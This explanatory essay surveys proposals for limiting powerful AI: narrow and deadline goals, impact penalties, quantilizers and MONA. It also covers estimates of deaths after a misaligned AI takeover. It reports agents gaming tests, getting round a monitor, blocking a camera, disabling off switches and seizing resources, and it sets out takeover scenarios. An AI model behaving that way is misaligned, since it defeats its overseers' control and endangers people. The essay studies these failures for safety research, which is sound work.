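The Riemann hypothesis made a good example because it looked so hard that no amount of computing seemed certain to be enough, so an AI could always use more. But the proof took about six weeks with existing hardware. An agent that wanted only to *find* a proof would have had it by mid-November with no need to take anything from anyone, which removes the most obvious motive in Minsky's version.

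A narrow goal doesn't remove an agent's motive to make sure it has succeeded. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that the proof could still be wrong if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. Mathematicians accept that risk because, after they had run several programs on several machines, more checking soon stopped being worth the trouble. An agent that cared only about a correct proof would still have reason to run another program, and then to design its own computers to run it on. The Riemann example then has the same problem as the cauldron example, because the probability of success is already very close to 1 but the goal doesn't specify how close is enough.

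Claude behaved differently in the summer and, if anything, gave up too easily. Somebody who had read only Bostrom might have expected an AI this good at mathematics to be harder to stop than to start. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which Anthropic thinks helped Claude overcome its early doubts that it could make progress. When Claude had a result, it had its copies look for errors and prove the result again from scratch, then recommended that a human number theorist check the work.

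This is evidence that an AI can be very good at a narrow task without having a limitless drive to complete it. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because Claude could not have turned the solar system into hardware whatever its goals were. The thought experiment concerns an agent with both a single fixed goal and the means to rearrange planets, and the people who proved the hypothesis had no such agent.

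Most of the alarm over the proof was about the means used to produce it. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who later helped check the proof, had said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet". Yudkowsky, whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes, called the hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the methods to work on any task with a definite test, including making better AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which isn't yet weapons-grade.

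The speed surprised nearly everyone. As Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus had been 2035 only days earlier, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Some people replied that the problem must have been easier than it looked. Soares accepted this, but said that finding far more efficient ways to build AI might also be easier than it looks. Williams also considers the opposite reading, that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that AI will still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

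If Yudkowsky and Häggström are right, AI may be able to do enormous damage sooner than most people thought, but that isn't evidence about what an agent with a narrow goal would do with that ability.

### The contents of this box until Friday

Designers could try to limit the goal itself in both space and time. Suppose an AI's score depends only on whether a gold ring stays in one box until midnight on Friday. The AI gets 1 if the ring stays and 0 if it leaves before then.

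Limiting the goal to the inside of a box does very little to restrict the AI's actions. Almost everything that could remove the ring comes from outside the box, such as a burglar, a flood or an owner who changes her mind, and the best ways to protect it are outside too. A thicker lid might help, but so would a concrete vault, a network of cameras and a street with no people in it. A powerful AI could get all of these, and its score would not count the loss to whoever owns the concrete and the street, because it covers only the ring.

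A time limit restrains the AI more. An AI that has to guard a ring until Friday gains nothing from a project that would only produce results next year, so it has no use for a fleet of spacecraft or solar collectors around the sun. It also has little reason to continue after the deadline. Checking raises the expected score only if the agent can still fix what it finds wrong, and on Saturday nothing can change whether the ring stayed in the box. An AI told to make ten paperclips with no deadline does have a reason to continue. *Superintelligence 12* explains Bostrom's point that such an AI always does better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping. It can count them again and replace any that turn out to be defective.

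A deadline removes most of the motive, but not all of it. The AI's clock might be wrong, and if nothing else affects the score, even a one-in-a-billion chance that it is still Friday is a reason to keep guarding. More seriously, the effects of the AI's actions continue after Friday. If it diverts a river on Wednesday to keep the cellar dry, the town downstream will still have no water the following month, and the score doesn't count that. If it builds guard machines that copy themselves, it has no reason to write the code that would shut them down on Saturday, because writing it takes time and adds nothing to the score. An indifferent AI with a one-week goal could therefore leave the world in a worse state than one that expected to need it later.

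Readers of *Superintelligence 12* proposed limiting the AI's actions as well as its goal. One suggested a limit on the energy it may use. Another added a limit on computing time, an order not to touch anything outside a given area, and permission to stop when it is between 89 and 95 per cent certain of success. This reader conceded that Bostrom discusses very similar ideas at length and still thinks the AI would be extremely hard to constrain.

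Limits on what an AI may do can leave gaps. An AI that may not touch anything outside a room still gives off heat and can still talk to its owner, who can leave the room and do what it suggests. An energy limit has to include the energy that other people and machines use on the AI's behalf. Permission to stop at 95 per cent removes the reason to flood the workshop for another 0.0009, but it doesn't rule out flooding the workshop if that is the first good enough plan the search finds. Quantilizers are an attempt to deal with this last problem. Such limits may still be worth having, but the protection they give comes from restricting what the AI does, not from the narrowness of its goal.

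### How much a narrow goal weakens the motive

*Superintelligence 12* mentions several kinds of preference that give an agent less reason to invest ambitiously. An agent that dislikes risk may prefer a safe small success to a huge project. If its goal takes few resources to fulfil, or if it cares only about the near future, it gains more from pursuing its goal directly than from building infrastructure or making itself more intelligent.

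Caring mostly about the near future can have an enormous effect on what an AI does. Suppose an AI scores a point for each paperclip, but each day of delay halves a paperclip's value. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if the AI could turn every one of them into a paperclip, together they would be worth less than one paperclip today if they arrived 266 days from now, because 2²⁶⁶ is greater than 10⁸⁰. An AI with this goal would therefore never start a project to convert the galaxy.

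An impatient AI might still convert the neighbourhood. If the value of a paperclip halves with each day's delay, a week's delay divides it by 2⁷, or 128. An AI that stops work for a week to build a new factory therefore comes out ahead if the factory is more than 128 times as fast as the old one. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a superintelligence might develop molecular nanotechnology in about a week, and such machinery could easily exceed that speed. Impatience therefore protects people only if remaking the world is slow compared with the AI's horizon, and nobody knows how slow it would be. Designers could make the AI even more impatient, perhaps by training it only on short tasks, but that would make it less useful for jobs that take months.

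A ceiling on the score also makes even a weak restraint effective. Once the broom's score reaches 0.999 out of 1, it can gain only 0.001 more. If it also lost 0.01 whenever the floor got wet, it would put down the bucket. The same penalty would make no difference to an agent that scores a point for every paperclip and could make a trillion of them. This is a good reason to give a machine a small job with a definite end, though that isn't enough to make it safe. Its designers still have to include the floor in the score, and a penalty for wet floors doesn't protect the reservoir.

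## The case that an AI's effects can be limited by design

Some researchers have looked for a penalty that would cover changes to the floor, the reservoir and everything else without anyone having to list them. They accept much of the argument about powerful maximisers, but they think the danger comes from maximising without limit. In their view, an agent with a crude goal could still be useful and safe if it were penalised for changing the rest of the world, or if it searched less hard for the best plan.

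Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from everyday goals such as filtering spam and curing one person's cancer. A very powerful AI could stop the spam by shutting down the internet and eliminate the cancer by killing the patient. Designers can add exceptions, but the list has to grow as the AI becomes more capable. Armstrong and Levinstein would rather define "low impact" once, in general terms, and attach it to any goal. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review such proposals and describe them as addressing the "do nothing else" part of a task, which made Yudkowsky's strawberry example difficult.

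### Charging an agent for change

An impact penalty gives the agent a score of this form:

score = task reward − weight × change from a baseline

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a vase and an omelette to illustrate how a penalty for side effects should work. An agent crossing a room could save a moment by walking through a vase, and the penalty for breaking it should outweigh the moment saved. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking them. A flat ban on irreversible actions would protect the vase but would also stop the agent from making the omelette.

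Armstrong and Levinstein write the score as U = u − μR, where u is the task, R the impact and μ the weight. They cap u, as with the cauldron, but not R, so no success at the task can make up for an enormous impact. They measure impact against a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then has to predict how the future would differ depending on whether the signal got through.

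Strictly speaking, everything the AI does changes the whole future. Suppose it serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, the voter changes sides, and Alice wins a close election that Bob would have won. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as a large impact, because nobody could have predicted it. They therefore compare probabilities, using millions or billions of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for one full set of values, then

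R = the largest value, over every V, of |P(V if on) − P(V if off)|

Few of these variables matter in themselves, and nobody has to measure them. The hope is that an AI can't seize much of the planet without disturbing some of them. As it stands, the formula has a flaw. With billions of variables, every exact combination is extremely improbable, so the difference in any combination's probability could be tiny even if the AI had changed the world drastically, as long as enough details remained unpredictable. Comparing the variables one at a time would avoid this. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula only as one possible measure, and they admit that an AI already in control of the world could set the variables to any values it liked.

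Choosing the weight is also hard. Armstrong and Levinstein think it is unsafe to start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. The designers might lower μ a million times with no result, and the next step might take the AI past useful behaviour to dangerous behaviour. There might not even be a safe setting in between. If the AI achieves anything, people will hear about it, and the news could affect economic policy or the development of AI. An AI that can predict those effects has to count them as part of its impact.

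### What counts as doing nothing

The choice of baseline has caused some of the strangest behaviour in experiments. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in *gridworlds*, boards on which a simple agent moves one square at a time. The agents learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn reward.

One gridworld was a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carried a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal square. When the baseline was the starting state, two of the three measures of change led the agent to take the sushi off the belt. The agent was penalised for changes that other people made, including the customer eating the sushi, so it had a reason to prevent them.

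A baseline in which the agent had never acted solves this problem, since the customer eats the sushi in that world too, but it creates another. In a second gridworld, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase about to fall off a belt and break. Under several versions of the penalty, it rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counted as a change, and the penalty continued for as long as the vase stayed intact. An AI that cured a patient could have the same reason to undo the cure.

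The *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalised once, when it rescues the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. This baseline worked on both belts, but it depends on inaction being harmless. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing, so an agent driving the car would get no penalty for spilling the coffee, which would have spilled in the crash anyway.

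Delayed effects are also a problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open its front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for this predicted damage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, however, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent gets no credit for closing the door to save it. The paper therefore returns to a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the beginning of the task.

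### Measuring lost options

The designers also need a measure of change. They could check whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, but then any irreversible action brings the maximum penalty, and breaking a hundred vases is penalised no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, is based on how much harder each possible state of the world has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states, ignoring any gains. In a third gridworld, an agent had to move a box to get past it. Under the simpler measure, the agent pushed the box permanently into a corner whichever baseline was used, but under relative reachability it took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

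The 2020 paper gives a reason for measuring options. Side effects matter because people will want other things done in the same place later, and a broken vase, for example, can no longer hold flowers. The agent therefore earns a bonus for remaining able to do possible future tasks. By itself, this bonus would give the agent a reason to take food from a person who was about to eat it, since a future task might need the food. To prevent this, the agent gets credit only for tasks that would still have been possible if it had followed the default course.

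On the easier boards, an agent with no bonus caused one or two side effects per game, while an agent that computed the bonus exactly caused none and left the sushi alone. On the hardest board, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the bonus caused about one side effect per game on that board, compared with three for an agent without the bonus.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the list of states with a handful of extra goals. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it pays whenever an action changes how well it *could* pursue them:

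R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the most the agent could still expect to score on extra goal i after the action, and λ is the weight. Suppose a factory robot has three extra goals, on which it could score 10, 8 and 6 if it did nothing. Knocking over a tin of paint would change these to 10, 5 and 5. The changes add up to 4, which is a sixth of the original total of 24. With λ at 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues used by default, the penalty for the spill is about 0.11, so the robot will spill the paint only if doing so raises its task reward by more than that.

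Turner and colleagues generated the extra goals at random, and five were enough. Random goals can work because spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, including the goal the designers would have written if they had thought of everything.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that hid from the people coming to switch it off would be penalised for keeping abilities it was about to lose. The same rule should discourage it from seizing resources. Energy and machinery help with nearly any goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom argued, so acquiring them should make the agent better able to achieve most of the extra goals and bring a large penalty.

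Turner and colleagues compared several designs in five gridworlds. The agent could fail by pushing a box into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back, or stopping a pallet on its way to somebody.

| Design | Box | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
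| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Attainable utility, never-acted baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Attainable utility, charging for losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The version of relative reachability in this test used the never-acted baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also have passed everything if it had used their baseline and penalised gains as well. The table is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for the extra goals.

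A more serious worry about using attainable utility on a superintelligence is that it measures what the *agent* can still do. A small robot that breaks a vase can't mend it. A superintelligence might be able to replace the vase, the house and the street, so destroying them would hardly affect its ability to achieve any extra goal. The penalty would then be small, even if the loss mattered greatly to the people who lived there. The penalty for gaining ability helps only if the destruction makes the agent more capable.

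### Tests in a less tidy world

Most of the early gridworlds had a few dozen states and one obvious thing to break. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid, earns points for building patterns in marked squares or removing red cells, and then heads for the exit. The green patterns growing nearby are easy to wreck, and the agent's reward does not depend on them. Testers measure the damage by comparing the green cells with those on a copy of the board that ran without the agent.

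Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple penalty, a charge for every cell that differed from its starting value. On still boards where the agent had to build patterns, it bought safety with performance:

| Weight of penalty | Share of task done | Share of possible damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 35% |
| 1 | 42% | 21% |
| 2 | 27% | 13% |

The penalty did worse on boards where new yellow cells kept appearing at random. When the task was to remove red cells, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the disturbance to the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. The agent was destroying new growth to return the board to its starting state, as in the sushi problem. In a third task, where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64 per cent to 6.7 per cent without reducing the damage.

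Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. They used only one extra goal, which came from a small neural network trained to summarise the board in a single number. Across the four tasks, the penalised agent caused 28, 39, 63 and about 75 per cent as much damage as an agent with no penalty. It also earned 11 per cent more reward on the 39 per cent task, where the board kept producing new cells, but it earned less on the 63 per cent task. The simple penalty did less damage on two of the tasks with a still board, but on the changing board it usually left the agent wandering without earning any reward. Attainable utility preservation also stopped the agent from moving at all when the penalty's weight was too large.

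These are good results for a method that has no information about which cells matter. But the agents were tested on the boards they had trained on, and even the best result leaves more than a quarter of the damage. That might satisfy a factory owner, but it is far from enough if Ruthenis is right that a slight error of aim is as deadly as a large one.

### Penalties for language models

A language-model agent is a text-predicting AI that can also act, for instance by editing files or sending messages. It can't easily list every state of the world or calculate how well it could achieve a set of extra goals, so recent work uses only parts of the older designs.

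Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the comparison with a cautious default action but replace the extra goals with scores from several weaker overseers. They also adjust the weight during use, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after a good one. This is a neat answer to the problem of setting μ, and in their tests on coding tasks and text games, the rate of bad outcomes stayed close to the target. But the weight rises only after a bad outcome, so the method can't guarantee that the first failure will be small.

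*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm a team that isn't there to object. A penalty for such harm cut the share of risky favours that did damage from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. SafeLife showed roughly the same trade-off seven years earlier. Here, though, the researchers specified the harm in advance, which a general impact penalty is supposed to make unnecessary. They also tried telling the agents which errors their earlier edits had caused, which let the agents keep granting favours but choose safer ways to do them.

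Other safeguards block actions instead of penalising them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one system that gives each use of a tool the least access it needs and another that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A common standard for connecting models to tools also lets developers label a tool "destructive", though the label is only advisory. Reversibility was also the concern in the gridworlds. Blocking an action doesn't require choosing a penalty weight, but somebody has to recognise the dangerous action beforehand, and an agent much cleverer than the people who wrote the rules may find a dangerous action they missed.

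### Choosing among ordinary plans

An agent could also be safer if it optimised less hard. Letting it stop at the first good enough plan doesn't make it safe, as the flooded workshop showed. The agent might even build a maximiser, because that would be a good enough plan too. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantilizer instead, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's paper, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

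A quantilizer needs a source of ordinary plans, such as the plans a human trader might come up with, and a fraction q. It works as follows:

1. Take the whole range of ordinary plans, each with its usual probability.
2. Rank them by how well they should score on the goal.
3. Keep the best plans, down to the point where together they make up a fraction q of the total probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its usual probability.

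Each remaining plan becomes at most 1/q times as likely as it was before, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of an ordinary plan. With q at 0.1, the agent does at most ten times as much harm on average as the process it draws plans from. This limit holds for any kind of harm, including harm to things nobody thought to mention, which makes it an unusually direct answer to the death ray argument.

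Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous and q is 0.001. In the worst case, every disastrous plan scores in the top thousandth, from which the system picks. The disastrous plans had a millionth of the original probability and the top plans had a thousandth, so the chance of picking a disaster is one in a thousand. A maximiser would always pick the top-scoring plan, which might be disastrous. If the designers lower q to one in a million, the bound rises to 1 and no longer limits the risk.

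The bound applies to a single choice. An agent that makes a thousand independent choices, each with a one-in-a-thousand risk, has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster, whereas a person making a thousand ordinary choices would have about a 0.1 per cent chance. Choosing one plan for the whole year is safer than choosing a new one every hour, but it also gives the agent fewer chances to do better than a person. Krakovna and colleagues object in their 2020 paper that a quantilizer will still pick harmful actions some of the time, because the method does not remove the reason for them. The designers also have to know that ordinary plans are safe, and a disaster rate of one in a million is very hard to check.

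Quantilizers are least helpful for the tasks that Yudkowsky cares about most. With q at 0.001, the agent does about as well as a person on their best day in a thousand, which is enough for trading shares or running a warehouse. But hardly any ordinary plan would produce two strawberries that match cell for cell. If one plan in 10³⁰ would work, the agent is likely to succeed only if q is about 10⁻³⁰, which is so small that the bound is useless.

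### Rewarding one step at a time

An agent seizes a reservoir because of what the water will let it do later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such foresight because it credits an early action with the rewards that follow from it. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose removing that credit.

Under MONA, training adjusts each action using only the immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer. Training does not reinforce a move for a benefit the overseer cannot foresee, even if the move would lead to a large reward ten steps later.

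Farquhar and colleagues tested this against *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which was rewarded according to whether it passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of proper tests. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. In an experiment on simulated loan decisions, ordinary training taught the model to get round a monitor and use information it was supposed to ignore, but MONA didn't.

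The third experiment used a gridworld in which the agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both blocks into the hole, scoring twice. The MONA agent pushed in one block and stopped. It had no penalty for touching the camera, but it didn't obstruct it because doing so brought a reward only later.

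The protection disappears if the overseer judges actions by their results. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened after each action, the reward hacking came back. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the software experiment, for example, the model could still have written a program that output the expected answers without computing them. An agent also has reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. The designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for a person to judge and too small to do terrible harm. For a superintelligence, such a step might be very short.

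### Whether a limited AI would be worth building

Farquhar and colleagues use a game of Go to illustrate a drawback of MONA. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. An agent that learns only what people can follow won't learn such moves, but it also won't learn harmful ones that people can't follow.

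A more awkward problem with an impact penalty is that it would forbid Yudkowsky's pivotal act unless the designers made an exception. Stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AI is about as large an impact as an AI could have. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest some exceptions. In one, two AIs each work out one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid heading for the Earth. Each AI measures its impact as if the other were switched off. The laser would then miss anyway, so giving the right coordinate would change little, and the penalty allows both AIs to give it. The laser hits the asteroid, although neither AI has had a large impact by its own measure. The scheme fails if the AIs can see each other working. Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that, by the same arithmetic, many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact that none of them counts.

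A laboratory could also leave out limits if it decides their drawbacks are too great. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2020 that developers might "cut corners" on safety to gain an advantage. Their agents sometimes did better with the penalty than without it, and when that happens, developers have no reason to leave it out. But those agents were still learning, and the penalty may have happened to steer them towards good strategies. If an agent has already found the best way to do its task, a penalty can't improve its performance. The closer an AI comes to being the perfect optimiser in the death ray argument, the more likely it is that a limit will make it less useful to its owner.

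For ordinary work, the loss of performance may well be acceptable. A company that wants its accounts done doesn't want an AI that takes over the bank, and it would gladly give up a little speed to avoid one. Laboratories racing to build the most capable system are the most tempted to refuse such limits. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, whose mistakes they consider limited in scale and usually detectable. If laboratories follow that advice, they will have to accept the loss of performance later, when their systems are far more powerful and a rival that refuses the limits has more to gain.

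## The case that a misaligned superintelligence might spare people

If a laboratory builds a superintelligence with the wrong goal and no limit on its effects, people might still hope to survive because space is so big. An AI that can mine asteroids and surround stars to collect their energy would seem not to need the Earth. Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly to answer this hope. He argues that an indifferent AI would take the Earth's energy as well as the Sun's.

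A reader might object that people haven't killed all the cows. Soares answers that cows survive partly because nobody yet knows how to turn a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow. Horses lost much of their usefulness when the car arrived, and their numbers fell dramatically. Those with no economic use survive because some people enjoy having them. An AI that enjoyed having people around would spare them too, but Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it.

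Christiano thinks a tiny bit of caring could easily arise by accident, and that it might well be enough.

### What it would cost to leave people alive

In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually have. Most of that gain would come from expanding sooner, since keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI's expansion by something "more like a month than a year". The extra speed from burning the biosphere for fuel would be negligible by comparison.

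Delay reduces the resources the AI can eventually use, because the expanding universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion per year of delay. A month's delay would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

Christiano compares this with human spending. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment. They would also do so for many stranger causes, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If sparing people takes such a small share of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference decides the matter. An AI that slightly wanted people to live would spare them, and one that slightly wanted them dead would kill them even if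 it had no use for their atoms.

The human example is less comforting than it looks, because people spend far more than $100 a year on chimpanzees but not enough to keep their forests standing. Weak concern protects the weaker party only when protection takes few resources, and Christiano's low estimate of those resources applies to an AI that has already won. During a war between AIs, a lead of a few days might decide which of them gets most of the universe, so an AI could be unwilling to wait even an hour for people's sake. Christiano considers this the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He also worries about weak AIs that kill people to win power, and about AIs with some special use for the Earth, such as turning it into a data centre. Overall, he estimates about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths.

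Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI would quickly gain a decisive lead. He accepted that an AI might well care a little about something resembling people, but he expects such an AI to build an improved version of them, which he counts as killing the originals. He also insisted that his post was only about an AI with no concern for people at all. He and Christiano seem to agree about that case, so their dispute is about how often a misaligned AI would have no concern for people.

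### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt estimates the death toll in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He guesses that if misaligned AIs had seized practically all power, about 50 per cent of the people then living would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance that everyone would. He warns that the subject is very speculative and that his notes are "pretty low-effort".

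He considers three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% die on average |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | About 25% die on average, on the same condition |
| A wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

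Greenblatt agrees with Soares that if the AIs have no reason to keep people alive, large-scale industrial expansion would kill everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans or taking the planet apart. But he thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small reason to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small reason isn't enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that people survive the expansion. He raises this to about 75 per cent because the AIs might care about people much more than slightly, or might not want to expand quickly at all.

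The three chances of extinction add up to a little under 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 points and brings the average death toll to 50 per cent. Half of that average comes from cases with no survivors, and much of the rest from cases where most people die, so it doesn't mean that he expects half of humanity to survive.

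He lists several ways in which an AI might care slightly about people and let them die anyway. It might be so impatient that a month's delay seems a serious loss. It might be racing other AIs and risk losing if it delays. Or it might never get round to saving anyone, since people and organisations are notoriously bad at carrying out tiny, easy priorities that have nothing to do with their main work.

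### Where a reason to spare people might come from

Training might give an AI some concern for people. The AI might also expect someone else to reward it for sparing them, such as aliens it meets later who dislike the killing of weaker species. Some versions of this idea involve *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict that the other will do the same. A human civilisation elsewhere that had kept control of its AIs might make such a trade to save people here.

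In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later estimated the two sources separately. He thought there was about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough by themselves to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He put the chance that trade would give them reason to spend that much at about 75 per cent, provided they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one reason would be 84 per cent, close to his original 85. But Greenblatt says they are correlated, and the trade figure depends on those two conditions, so the combined chance should be lower. By then he had become more pessimistic, with about a 35 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills most people and 25 per cent for something like extinction.

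One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that the AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. This reader put the chance that it would acquire such concern in training at only 1 per cent, reasoning that a laboratory able to instil it properly would probably have prevented the takeover.

Trade is a strange thing to depend on, because nobody has any evidence about who the buyers are, or whether there are any. One commenter pointed out that some buyers might pay for living people while others might prefer a frozen copy of humanity to study, and an AI that stored everyone as data could sell to more of them. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered as bad as death.

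Even a successful rescue might not leave people with much. An AI with a very weak motive to spare people could put everyone in shelters and then boil the oceans, because shelters would delay it less than preserving the planet. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might delay it even less. The post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents a milder version, in which people live well on a small share of resources but never regain control of their future. Greenblatt doesn't think replacing his figures with much worse ones should change what anyone does now, since an AI takeover would be terrible either way.

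Another forecaster, writing in 2026, likes some of Greenblatt's approach but expects about 89 per cent of people to die if AIs take over. The forecaster argues that people who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or have to exterminate them. Defences such as armies, hospitals and power grids would hold the death toll down until they failed, and then it would rise very fast. The forecaster compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of fatal accidents kill everyone on board, and few kill around half the passengers and crew.

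The comparison with airliners is a reason to expect that either very few people or nearly everyone would die. It doesn't show which is more likely, so it can't by itself justify raising the average from 50 to 89 per cent. The argument about resistance can justify this if an AI that has nearly won still has reason to fear people. Greenblatt's commenters also disagreed about this. Greenblatt observed that human coups tend to kill few people, and others answered that a general who seizes power needs a population to govern, whereas an AI with enough robots doesn't.

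### A fraction or a fixed amount

Christiano and Greenblatt suppose that an AI that cared slightly about people might give a small fraction of its resources to keeping them alive, however large those resources turned out to be. The most important objection is that the AI might instead place a small fixed value on people's survival. In a big enough universe, what it could gain by not sparing them would exceed that value.

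A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compared the AI's choice to buying fruit. If peaches and apples cost the same, a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and has no taste for variety, will buy only peaches rather than spend 1 per cent of the budget on apples. By the same reasoning, an AI that values the Earth a little, but values what it could build in a distant galaxy much more, will always choose the galaxy.

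A month's delay would lose only one part in 60 billion of what is within reach, but the absolute loss is large. About 20 billion galaxies are still reachable, and they contain some 10²¹ stars. At Ord's rate, waiting a month would lose about a third of a galaxy, or 17 billion stars. That is roughly two stars for every person alive, which is a lot to give up for a stranger.

The reader who doubted that AIs would care imagined one that loses a point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing all eight billion people would lose this AI as many points as it would gain from eight million stars, so it wouldn't kill them to gain a single solar system. The reader thought it would slow its expansion to keep people alive. But at Ord's rate, about 380,000 stars go out of reach every minute, so the AI would wait only about 21 minutes. Although it cares about people,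 it would kill them unless it could get everyone to safety within that time.

Greenblatt accepted that an AI which cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare anyone. He predicted a different kind of caring, like that of a person who would give up a billionth of their wealth even after learning that they are extremely rich. He argued that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He also asked whether humans who met aliens on a small planet would destroy them to build computers there, when leaving them alone would mean giving up so little.

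Most people would probably say no, which is some evidence that a mind can care in this way, but weaker evidence that AIs will. One critic thought the tendency to ignore numbers was a human quirk that would badly damage a superintelligence's other abilities if it applied generally. Another replied that humans wouldn't reliably leave the aliens alone either if the aliens' way of life disgusted them.

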